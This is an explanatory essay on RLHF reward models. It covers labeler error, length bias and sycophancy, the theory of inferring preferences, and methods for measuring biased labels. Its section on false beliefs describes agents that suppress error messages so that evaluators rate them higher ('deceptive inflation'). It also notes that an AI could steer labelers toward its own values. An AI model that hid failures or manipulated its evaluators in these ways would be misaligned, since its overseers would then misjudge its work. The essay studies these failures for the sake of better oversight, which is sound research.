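# Should a reward model learn to overrule systematic errors by its labelers?

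## How reward models learn from labelers, and what overruling them means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers use it when they cannot write down in advance what makes an answer good, as with tone, helpfulness or safety, but people can still tell a better answer from a worse one. The people who judge the answers, called labelers, may be contractors at a data vendor or ordinary users who pick one of two replies. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices and to score any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

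A reward model that predicts labelers' choices well also predicts their systematic mistakes. If labelers tend to pick the longer answer whether or not the extra length helps, the reward model will score long answers higher, and a language model trained on those scores will become long-winded. Whoever builds a reward model therefore has to decide whether to correct such mistakes, and by what standard.

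### From a choice to a score

Training a reward model starts with a labeler choosing between two answers to a prompt. The record of that choice is a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several chatbots. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The labeler chose the second answer.

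The labeler was right, since Zuma had left office in 2018. But the better answer is also longer and more cautious, and *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a preference label records the choice without the reason for it. This one pair is consistent with rewarding either correctness or length. The label is also only comparative. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that both answers to a prompt can be wrong, with the chosen one merely less so. Many interfaces ask labelers to rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-step scale, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between the two answers before training.

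To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model (the base model) and replace its output layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that produces one number. They fit that number, the score r, with the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how scores relate to choices:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. For each label, the training loss is

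−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeler picks A. If the labeler picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap. If the labeler picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows it. The slope of the loss, which sets how hard training pushes the scores, is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore pushes them almost three times as hard as one that fits them, whether or not the labeler was right. Ordinary reward modeling is designed to follow its labelers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes the reward model as an imitation of human evaluations, fitted to what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits them.

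The last step trains the policy, the language model that will answer users. It generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers maximize the average score minus a penalty:

average r(answer) − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. The reference is usually the base model after a first round of training on example answers. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into text that exploits flaws in the reward model, sometimes nonsense. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference, whether the reward model's scores are sound or mistaken. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that a small tilt toward agreement with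 users can grow during this step.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the policy itself, scoring an answer by how much its probability has risen relative to the reference model. DPO trains on the same labels, mistakes included, and much of the recent work on correcting labels uses it.

### Random and systematic error

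Labelers often disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three RLHF projects, both among labelers and between labelers and researchers. Two people may disagree because one of them is wrong or because they want different things from an answer, and the labels alone don't show which. The arithmetic that follows applies when one answer is better, as in the case of the South African president.

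A random error is a wrong label whose direction is unrelated to any feature of the answers. A systematic error recurs in the same direction whenever some feature or condition is present. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not systematic ones. If each label is independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 25 labels is right about 98% of the time. But if labelers favor longer answers, each label might be right only 40% of the time when the wrong answer is longer. On those pairs, a majority of 25 would be right about 15% of the time, which is worse than a single labeler.

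| Labels per pair | Majority right, if each label is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each label is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

A reward model ends up favoring the answer that most labels favor, as a majority vote would. With many labels on a pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a label favors the better answer. If 70% of labels are right, the better answer scores 0.85 higher. If only 40% are right, the worse answer scores 0.41 higher, and more labels only make the estimate of that wrong gap more precise. Random error does less damage. When 90% of labels favor the better answer, the gap is 2.2. Flipping a random fifth of all the labels lowers that share to 74% and the gap to about 1.05, but the better answer still scores higher.

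Length bias is choosing the longer answer when its extra length adds no value. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets. It also presents evidence that two common length corrections more than doubled failures on prompts where labelers favored the longer answer.

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's beliefs even when they are false or unwise. Labelers encourage it when they favor answers that match the user's views. *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists sycophancy among the unsolved biases of reward models, and tests for it by taking questions that the reward model scores correctly and adding an answer suggested by the user.

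Fatigue makes labelers less careful during long stretches of labeling, and payment per item gives tired labelers a reason to hurry. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines three people who labeled sentiment rather than preferences. Their runs of identical labels grew from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches.

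A tired labeler may click at random, which adds random error, or fall back on a rule like "take the longer one", which adds systematic error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) estimates the effect of strain that pushes many labelers the same way. If a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, and strain shifts their choices toward one answer by 15 percentage points, that answer's overall share rises by three points. In a pair that should split evenly, it gets 53% of the choices, and its score lead is 0.12 when it should be zero. These figures are illustrative. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and nobody has yet measured the effect in RLHF data.

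Their calculation also shows that the table above assumes independent labels. Labelers who share a vendor, a schedule and a set of instructions may make correlated errors. With 1,000 labelers in groups of 200, and a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, the labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Correlation alone makes the average less precise but doesn't bias it, while a tendency to err in the same direction does, even if every labeler works alone.

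Labeling errors affect how a reward model judges more than the mislabeled pairs, because the model uses the labels to learn how much weight to give each feature. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated preference data with known true weights, flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, and measured the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. Random flips gave an average angle of 0.38 radians, against 0.15 with correct labels, so random error also does harm when data are limited. Flips tied to an irrelevant feature gave 0.59. A standard correction for the overall flip rate changed neither figure. Their own method, which estimates the reliability of each label separately, reduced the angle for these systematic flips only to 0.57.

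### What to do with a suspect label

A developer who suspects a label can keep it, down-weight it, remove it, reverse it or have it judged again. Luo and colleagues place the first four on one scale. Give each label a reliability w between 0 and 1, and write the chance of seeing the recorded choice as

w × P(recorded choice) + (1 − w) × P(opposite choice),

where both probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula. The table applies this to the earlier pair, in which A leads B by 1 and the labeler picked B.

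| Treatment | w | Pull on the scores | Effect on the labeler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0.73 toward B | Defers to it |
| Down-weight | ¾ (anything between ½ and 1) | 0.26 toward B | Learns less from it |
| Remove | ½ | none | Declines to learn from it |
| Reverse | 0 | 0.27 toward A | Overrules it |
| Judge again | set by the new verdict | toward A or B | Overrules it if the new verdict is A and replaces the old one |

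Overruling a labeler means scoring the answer they rejected above the one they chose. Reversing a label always does this, and getting a new judgment does it when the second judge disagrees and their choice replaces the first. Down-weighting or removing a single label only reduces or eliminates its influence, but applying either by rule to many labels can overrule the labelers as a group. For example, if ten people judge a pair of answers and six choose the longer one, a filter that removes three of those six labels makes the shorter answer win four to three, even though it reverses no labels.

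In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) argue for correcting reversed labels rather than removing them, because removal wastes the information they still carry. Their method treats each label as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied, and weights three corresponding updates: reinforcing the label, reversing it, and pulling the two scores together. The more strongly a label contradicts the policy's own scores, the more weight its reversal gets. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the resulting policies won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

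That gain is weaker evidence for reversing labels than it looks, because a policy can improve even when the overruled labelers were right. When Luo and colleagues ran the same method on data with known flips, it put about 11% of its weight on reversed labels, but no more of that weight fell on the flipped pairs than would by chance. The resulting policy still beat a DPO policy trained on clean labels, 54% to 46%. The method won by about as much when no labels had been flipped, so part of the benefit must come from something other than finding errors, perhaps from fitting every label less tightly.

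A single label is also limited evidence of whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that, if flipped and honest labels were equally common, someone who knew the true scores exactly would still misclassify a single label with probability 1 / (1 + e^gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. At a gap of 1, that is 27%. Getting below 5% takes a gap of about 3, at which honest labelers would almost all agree. Reversing a label is least safe when the scores are close, which is also when a second judgment adds the most.

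Large projects combine the treatments. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People checked a small part under a strict protocol that let them use search engines and AI tools but required them to make the final judgment themselves. Language models judged a much larger part, using similar examples that people had labeled. The team kept a pair without further checking if an existing reward model was already confident in the recorded choice. The team also found that discarded pairs improved the reward model once their labels were reversed. At this scale, models make most of the decisions about whom to believe, though the standard originally came from people.

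### The case for each side

A reward model trained to match its labelers' choices also learns their mistakes. The training loss has no term for labeler error, and more data makes the outcome worse on the affected pairs. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem because developers usually check a reward model against further human approval, and Casper and colleagues warn that failures in training and evaluation will then coincide. A developer who knows that labelers pick the wrong answer 60% of the time when it is longer, and trains on their choices anyway, has decided to reward wrong answers. Many of the labelers would presumably agree with correcting the error if they were shown it.

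A reward model that corrects its labelers needs a standard that doesn't come from their labels. The reward model in *From Constitutions to Control* scores answers on a list of named behaviors. Its preference labels came from Gemma, a Google language model told to follow the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted model gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers then barred undesirable behaviors from having positive weights and desirable ones from having negative weights. This overruled the labels without changing them, and it worked because someone had already sorted the behaviors into good and bad. The researchers still left two items about political argument unconstrained.

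For many disputed choices, no such document exists. If 60% of labelers pick the longer answer, they may be skimming or they may want the detail, and the percentage can't distinguish between the two. A designer who calls this length bias may be right, or may simply prefer short answers. In the second case, the correction is value substitution, because it replaces the labelers' preferences with the designer's. The danger is greatest for labelers in a minority. Casper and colleagues observe that current methods treat differences between people as noise, so the majority prevails. A careless label and a sincere minority view can differ from the model's scores by the same amount, and a method that reverses labels because of that difference will reverse both.

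## Deciding what counts as a labeler's error

A developer who wants to correct labelers' errors needs an error model, an explicit assumption about how labelers' choices differ from what they should have chosen. Preference labels record only what labelers chose, so collecting more of them cannot establish what labelers should have chosen. The developer has to get that standard from another source and be ready to defend it.

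### Two readings of a preference for length

Suppose labelers compare pairs of answers that are equally good apart from their length, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that share corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Perhaps labelers value the extra length, and longer answers deserve the higher score. Or perhaps the length is worth nothing to them, and a habit such as skimming tilts their choices by the same amount. If v is the value of the extra length and b is the bias, then

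P(longer over shorter) = σ(v + b).

The labels fix the sum of v and b at 0.41 and leave the split open.

| Explanation | Value v | Bias b | Predicted share choosing the longer answer | Correct score for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers value length | 0.41 | 0 | 60% | 0.41 higher |
| Labelers have a bias toward length | 0 | 0.41 | 60% | the same |
| Some of each | 0.20 | 0.21 | 60% | 0.20 higher |
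| Labelers dislike length but have a strong bias toward it | −0.40 | 0.81 | 60% | 0.40 lower |

All four explanations predict the same labels, so testing a reward model on fresh labels cannot show which is right, but they imply different rewards. Suppose the longer answer now contains a mistake that lowers its quality by 0.3. Labelers will choose it about 53% of the time, whether the 0.41 is value or bias. The longer answer is still better by 0.11 if they value length, but if they don't, it is worse by 0.3, and a reward model that fits the labels will train the policy toward it.

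Both readings appear in the same chapter of a textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It lists verbosity bias among the common errors in preference data, but also notes that a detailed answer may please one user and seem too long to another. The 60% could even come from a divided group, in which 60% of labelers always want detail and 40% always want brevity. Giving each labeler several such pairs would reveal the division, but not whether either group's habit was a value or a bias.

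### Why behavior alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person with two parts: a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill, haste and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behavior π, where

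p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that every reward fits every behavior, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces that behavior whatever reward it receives. Someone who always picks the longer answer may want long answers, want short ones and choose badly, or not care. Further observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

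Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that the possible damage is large. They measure it by regret, the value lost by not following the best course of action. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which the regret is at least half its maximum. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behavior.

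Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, and the same rule might seem to help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because each adds only a few instructions to the program for π:

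- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants only to do whatever π does, and the planner takes the most rewarding action at each step.
- The person wants to avoid whatever π does, and the planner takes the least rewarding action at each step.

Under the first two pairs, the person never makes a mistake, while under the third, the person makes the worst possible mistake every time.

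An observer who relies on simplicity to explain a person's behavior also can't tell what the person wants from what they most want to avoid. If we take any pair of reward and planner that fits the behavior, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner do for each reward what it used to do for the reversed one, the behavior stays the same and the program grows by roughly one instruction.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. This step, which they offer as a conjecture, is weaker because human behavior is also complex, and the sensible account might be the shortest way to generate it. The argument from the reversed reward doesn't depend on the conjecture.

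People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behavior that observation alone can't provide. In their example, a poker player, Alice, has a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and expect to win, based on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he looks so sure of himself. Her call is consistent with both explanations. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would help, but interpreting what she did would still require many assumptions about how people pursue their aims.

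### How far the result applies to preference labels

The theorem covers every kind of planner, while ordinary reward modeling assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which choices depend only on the gap between scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the known result that, under this assumption and with unlimited comparisons, the choice probabilities determine every score up to a shared constant. Each probability corresponds to exactly one gap, so 60% can only mean a gap of 0.41. But the assumption removes the ambiguity by treating every regular influence on labelers as something they value, which is itself a normative assumption that labelers make random errors and no systematic ones.

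Without it, the ambiguity returns in full. Take any scores r at all, and let the bias on each pair be whatever the scores leave unexplained:

bias(A, B) = ln[P(A over B) / P(B over A)] − (r(A) − r(B)).

With these biases, the scores fit the labels perfectly. Reversed scores also fit if labelers choose the answers they value less. Models of labeler reliability have the same sign ambiguity.

Much of this is easy to exclude in practice. Few developers would take seriously the idea that their labelers are trying to pick the worse answer, and a few questions with known answers, like the one about the South African president, would be enough to detect it. Developers can also easily correct for screen position by randomizing which answer appears first, measuring how often labelers favor that position, and subtracting the effect. This correction makes the normative assumption that position has no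 bearing on quality, but hardly anyone would dispute that.

A developer can't classify the effects of length, confidence and agreement with the user as bias in the same way as the effect of screen position, because these features belong to the answer itself and a reasonable person might value them. For preference labels, the theorem therefore matters more as a warning about particular features like these than as a warning that labelers could want anything at all.

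If a reward model fits its labelers' choices as closely as possible and ignores the question of error, it will learn to repeat their mistakes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that more accurate prediction leads only to a perfect imitation of a person, and that to do better than the person, a system needs an error model to specify which parts of the behavior to discard. He therefore considers the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. In his view, the problem is unsolved even in an "easy" version, where the system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and must produce any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He also doubts that standard machine learning can find an error model, because it usually judges models by their accuracy, which doesn't measure whether the human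 decisions are good.

Reward models can outperform individual labelers by averaging out their random errors, and a policy may write answers that its labelers could judge but not produce. Neither advantage removes systematic errors. Christiano also allows that a simple error model has been good enough in narrow domains.

### Whether the label expresses a preference at all

Asking whether a labeler chose wrongly assumes that the labeler had a preference to get right. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that labelers often have none. Surveys have shown for decades that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. The paper distinguishes four kinds of response:

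| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the labeler answers because the task demands it | Exclude or down-weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A fault in the question or interface | Fix the task or screen labelers |
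| Genuine preference | A real value or taste | Train on it, and represent disagreement |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting responses by repeating questions in later sessions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. Genuine preferences should mostly stay the same. When the researchers removed the least consistent labelers from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

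The flips show how much the result depends on the filter, but they don't show that the majority left after filtering is right. Consistency is also a poor test for systematic error, since a labeler who always picks the longer answer would pass. The tests are most useful for finding labels that reflect no preference, which a developer should therefore neither defer to nor reverse.

### Standards for calling a label wrong

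The firmest standard is whether checkable facts contradict the labeler's choice, because those facts don't depend on anyone's taste. If a labeler prefers the answer that names Jacob Zuma as the current president of South Africa, a public record shows the mistake. But most pairs differ in tone, emphasis and completeness as well as accuracy, and fact-checking can't determine how much a wrong date should count against a clearer explanation. It also can't settle the length example, in which the two answers are equally accurate.

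Written labeling instructions allow more labels to count as errors. If they tell labelers to ignore length that adds no information, then favoring length is an error in the task, even if the labelers like longer answers. Labelers accepted the task, and outsiders can read and criticize the instructions. But the instructions express the developer's values, so enforcing them can't show that those values are right. They may also be vague. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each can apply that reading consistently and still judge a different quality from the one the developer meant. The fault then lies in the instructions, and reversing the labels would treat a reasonable reading of an ambiguous word as the labeler's error.

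A developer can instead ask labelers to choose again after giving them more time or information. In the length example, the developer might first show them a list of the points each answer makes. If the share choosing the longer answer drops from 60% to 50%, they had probably mistaken length for content. If it stays at 60%, they probably want the fuller explanation. Of all the standards, this one best protects against value substitution, because labelers make the final decision.

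Reflection has problems too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's views of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases. In one study they describe, researchers argued for a particular view of what was rational, and some participants changed their minds. Labelers who reconsider after hearing arguments may be correcting a mistake or yielding to whoever chose the arguments. If an AI system chose them, it could influence the revised labels toward its own values.

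Economists have debated whether to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize this practice in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In one experiment they discuss, students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is mistaken.

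Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently, and "SuperReasoner", who is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. They see no reason to assume that SuperReasoner would have a fixed preference. He has Joe's feelings, and if reasoning doesn't rank cake against fruit, he can follow the display without making a mistake. In their view, preference purification assumes that each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose wishes ordinary psychology distorts, and there is no support in psychology for such an agent. A developer who asks what a labeler would choose with full attention and information may likewise be looking for a preference that doesn't exist, for example between two good answers of different lengths.

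One reply is that a choice can be corrected by pointing to a conflict among views the person already holds, without assuming an inner agent. Consider a labeler who wants accurate answers, accepts that a source is reliable, and picks an answer that the source contradicts. Changing the pick is a smaller revision than changing what the labeler wants or believes. Thoma (2020) defends another approach, from the economists Bernheim and Rangel, which relies only on preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change. For labels, this would mean relying on choices that the labeler would repeat with a different screen order or at a different time of day.

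Both replies work for some labels, but neither settles the length example, where a labeler may hold no other view that conflicts with the choice and the choice may be stable. Infante and colleagues accept that people can make mistakes where an objective ranking exists, as when households pay more than they need to for identical energy. Their critique therefore doesn't apply to correcting factual errors, and it applies most strongly to correcting judgments of style and taste.

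The remaining standard is agreement among informed people. If nearly all experienced editors shown the same pairs consider the extra length padding, that is evidence that the labelers erred. This standard doesn't depend on one person's mood or on the developer's wording. But informed people can share a bias, and their tastes may differ from those of the model's users. Editors may dislike repetition that a beginner needs. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, so the result may depend on where the developer recruits the judges. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they know something the labelers didn't, such as whether a program runs, than when they only have different preferences.

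These standards can conflict, as when the instructions call for brevity but labelers, on reflection, still want detail. The developer may have good reasons to insist on short answers, such as cost or readability on small screens. Training the reward model to overrule the labels then enforces a product decision, and calling it error correction would hide that the preference is the developer's.

### Errors that come from false beliefs

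Labelers with sound values can also choose wrongly because they are mistaken about what they are judging. Correcting these errors is easier to justify, since the labelers would usually agree with the correction once they knew the facts.

Lang and colleagues study labelers who see only part of what an AI system did. In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the labeler reads a log. When an installation fails, the agent can let the error message appear or suppress it, so a labeler who sees no message has to guess what happened. Suppose the labeler values a visible failure at −3, a hidden failure at −5 and no attempt at 0, and thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability p. The labeler then values an empty log at −5p, which is better than a visible failure whenever p is below 60%. A labeler this trusting will reward the agent for hiding the error, even though they consider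 a hidden failure worse than a visible one.

Standard training on such labels rewards whatever looks best. Lang and colleagues define two failures that result. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better while making labelers overestimate it more. In overjustification, it sacrifices real value to stop labelers from underestimating it, for instance by filling the log with details they would rather not read. They prove that, when events fully determine what labelers see, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of these failures compared with a policy that is optimal but doesn't look it.

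A developer who knew what labelers believed could interpret their choices more accurately. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated labeler in four settings. Training that accounted for the labeler's beliefs produced the best policy in three of them, and standard training produced it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because a correct account of beliefs can still leave some values undetermined. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the labeler's choices determine only an average value for the two cases. Reward functions that strongly favor switching off the messages still fit every label.

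Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, interpret a labeler's feedback as a judgment of the behavior the labeler believed had occurred. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew that these evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could conclude that they valued grasping, and reward that.

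The same reasoning gives a third possible explanation of the 60%, which is that labelers care about thoroughness and not length, but assume that longer answers are more thorough. If a unit of thoroughness is worth 1 to them, and they believe the longer answer has 0.41 units more when the two are equally thorough, they will choose it 60% of the time. The right correction is to reward thoroughness and score these two answers equally. This requires knowing what labelers believe, and their beliefs must vary enough. If they always assume that thoroughness and confidence occur together in the same proportion, a developer can learn only the combined value of the two from their choices. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when labelers' beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Their work is theoretical, and they only sketch how a developer might use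 a large pretrained model to represent such beliefs.

Labelers may also be wrong about what the AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly but worse for one that swerves. A labeler who overestimates how well the car drives will recommend the short road.

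They simulated this on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares, varying how often the agent moved at random (its noise level) and how often the labeler assumed it did. An agent that never moved at random earned an average return of 7.92 when the labeler knew this, but 3.47 when the labeler assumed a noise level of 0.5. An agent with a noise level of 0.5 earned −7.36 when the labeler knew this, and −8.45 when the labeler assumed it never moved at random. Accurate beliefs usually led to the highest return, but at a noise level of 0.1, the agent did better when the labeler assumed no noise.

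Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment with 259 people recruited online. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving, in which one clip was faster and the other more cautious. After quality checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group, and the analysis used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash favored caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

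The heavy filtering makes the size of the effect uncertain, but the experiment supports the claim that labelers' beliefs about an AI system can change how they label the same clips. It doesn't show which labels were mistaken, because that depends on how well the car will drive after training, which nobody knows when the labeler chooses. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend telling labelers about the system's known limitations, or collecting labels in rounds and showing labelers how the latest version behaves. Both measures influence labelers' beliefs before they choose, so the developer has fewer labels to overrule.

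## Measuring whether labeling errors are random or systematic

Once a developer has a standard for calling labels wrong, it can measure how often labels fail to meet that standard and whether the errors tend in one direction. The cheapest tests need only more labels, and they detect random error well. Detecting systematic error requires questions with known answers or deliberate changes to what labelers see.

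### Repeated labels

A developer can start by showing labelers the same pair again some days later, with their earlier choices hidden. If a labeler picks a given answer with probability a each time, independently, the two choices match with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions they had once asked. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again, and they favored the same answer 68% of the time. The formula gives this rate if people follow their usual preference in four choices out of five. The match rate was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, though with so few pairs the difference could be chance. The scale included "about the same", and a move to that option counted as a mismatch, so people may have reversed their preference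 in fewer than 32% of pairs.

These people were the best available judges of what they wanted, yet they often contradicted themselves. They agreed with themselves 68% of the time, which is within the 63% to 77% range that RLHF projects have reported for agreement between different people. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that some of the apparent disagreement between labelers comes from individual labelers being inconsistent.

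Counting the changes in each direction between repeated labels can also reveal a shifting standard. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled excerpts from research papers, using "annoying" as one of the labels. Each unknowingly judged 80 items twice, and they gave 61 and 67 of them the same label both times. One person changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, a near-even split that random error would produce. The other changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few changes to tell whether the standard shifted.

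Comparing labelers' choices with each other's, as well as with their own earlier choices, helps reveal stable differences between them. If labelers repeat their own choices much more often than they match each other, they probably differ in taste or have personal biases. If both rates are low, the responses in each pair are close in quality or the labelers are careless.

Agreement among labelers is bound to rise when researchers select labels because they agree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people judged most pairs of answers on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. Agreement was 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843.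 Dropping another 22%, where the labels averaged out to no preference, raised it to 0.878. This filtering may remove careless labels, but it also removes the label of the one person who noticed that the popular answer was wrong.

Even unfiltered agreement can't rule out a shared bias, because the formula gives the same result for accuracies of a and 1 − a. Two labelers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs, and so do two labelers whose shared habit makes them right only 10% of the time.

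### Items with known answers

Known answers show which side of that symmetry the labelers are on. They can also separate random from systematic error, provided that the developer balances them. Suppose half of the test pairs have a longer right answer and half have a shorter one, and the extra length adds nothing. If labelers are right 85% of the time in the first half and 55% in the second, their overall accuracy of 70% conceals a strong length bias. In the Bradley–Terry model, where q is the pull of quality and b is the pull of length,

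q + b = ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 and q − b = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20,

so q is 0.97 and b is 0.77. Purely random error would have made the two accuracy rates equal.

Two reviewers with the same accuracy could have opposite biases, or none, so a signed measure of error is more useful than accuracy alone. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports a signed measure for each of its reviewers, who rated chatbot behavior that experts had also rated. One reviewer matched the experts exactly 71.2% of the time, differed from them by two or more steps 4.0% of the time, and had an average bias of −0.12.

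The expert rating was also among the reviewers' most common ratings in 84.1% of cases. The researchers reasonably took this as evidence that the experts were not outliers, but a bias shared by experts and reviewers would produce the same result. Test items also need defensible answers, which excludes many judgments of tone and style, and labelers who recognize a test item may take more care than usual.

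### Changing one feature at a time

When no answer is known to be right, a developer can change one feature and hold the rest constant. To test for length bias, the developer could add a paragraph that repeats what an answer already contains and count how often labelers choose the padded version. To test for sycophancy, the developer could change the user's stated opinion and keep both answers the same.

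Detecting a smaller bias takes a larger sample. A developer needs about 200 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting that labelers choose the padded answer 60% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting a rate of 53%, the shift in the illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, takes about 2,200.

Changing exactly one feature of an answer is difficult. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers that the same model wrote to the same question with and without stored facts about the user. People preferred the personalized answer in 38.7% of pairs and the other in 41.9%. When the model was instructed to personalize as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The stored facts could also have changed an answer's length, focus or tone, so these results don't isolate the effect of personalization. They also varied by model. Under the ordinary instructions, people preferred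 Claude Opus 5's personalized answers by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's non-personalized answers by 59.5% to 30.7%.

A cleaner experiment keeps the material the same and changes the form. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier study in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. The order of the questions can't change what a tweet says, so at least one of the rates must be wrong, although the experiment doesn't show which. Everyone who uses the same form shares the shift, so their agreement with each other doesn't reveal it.

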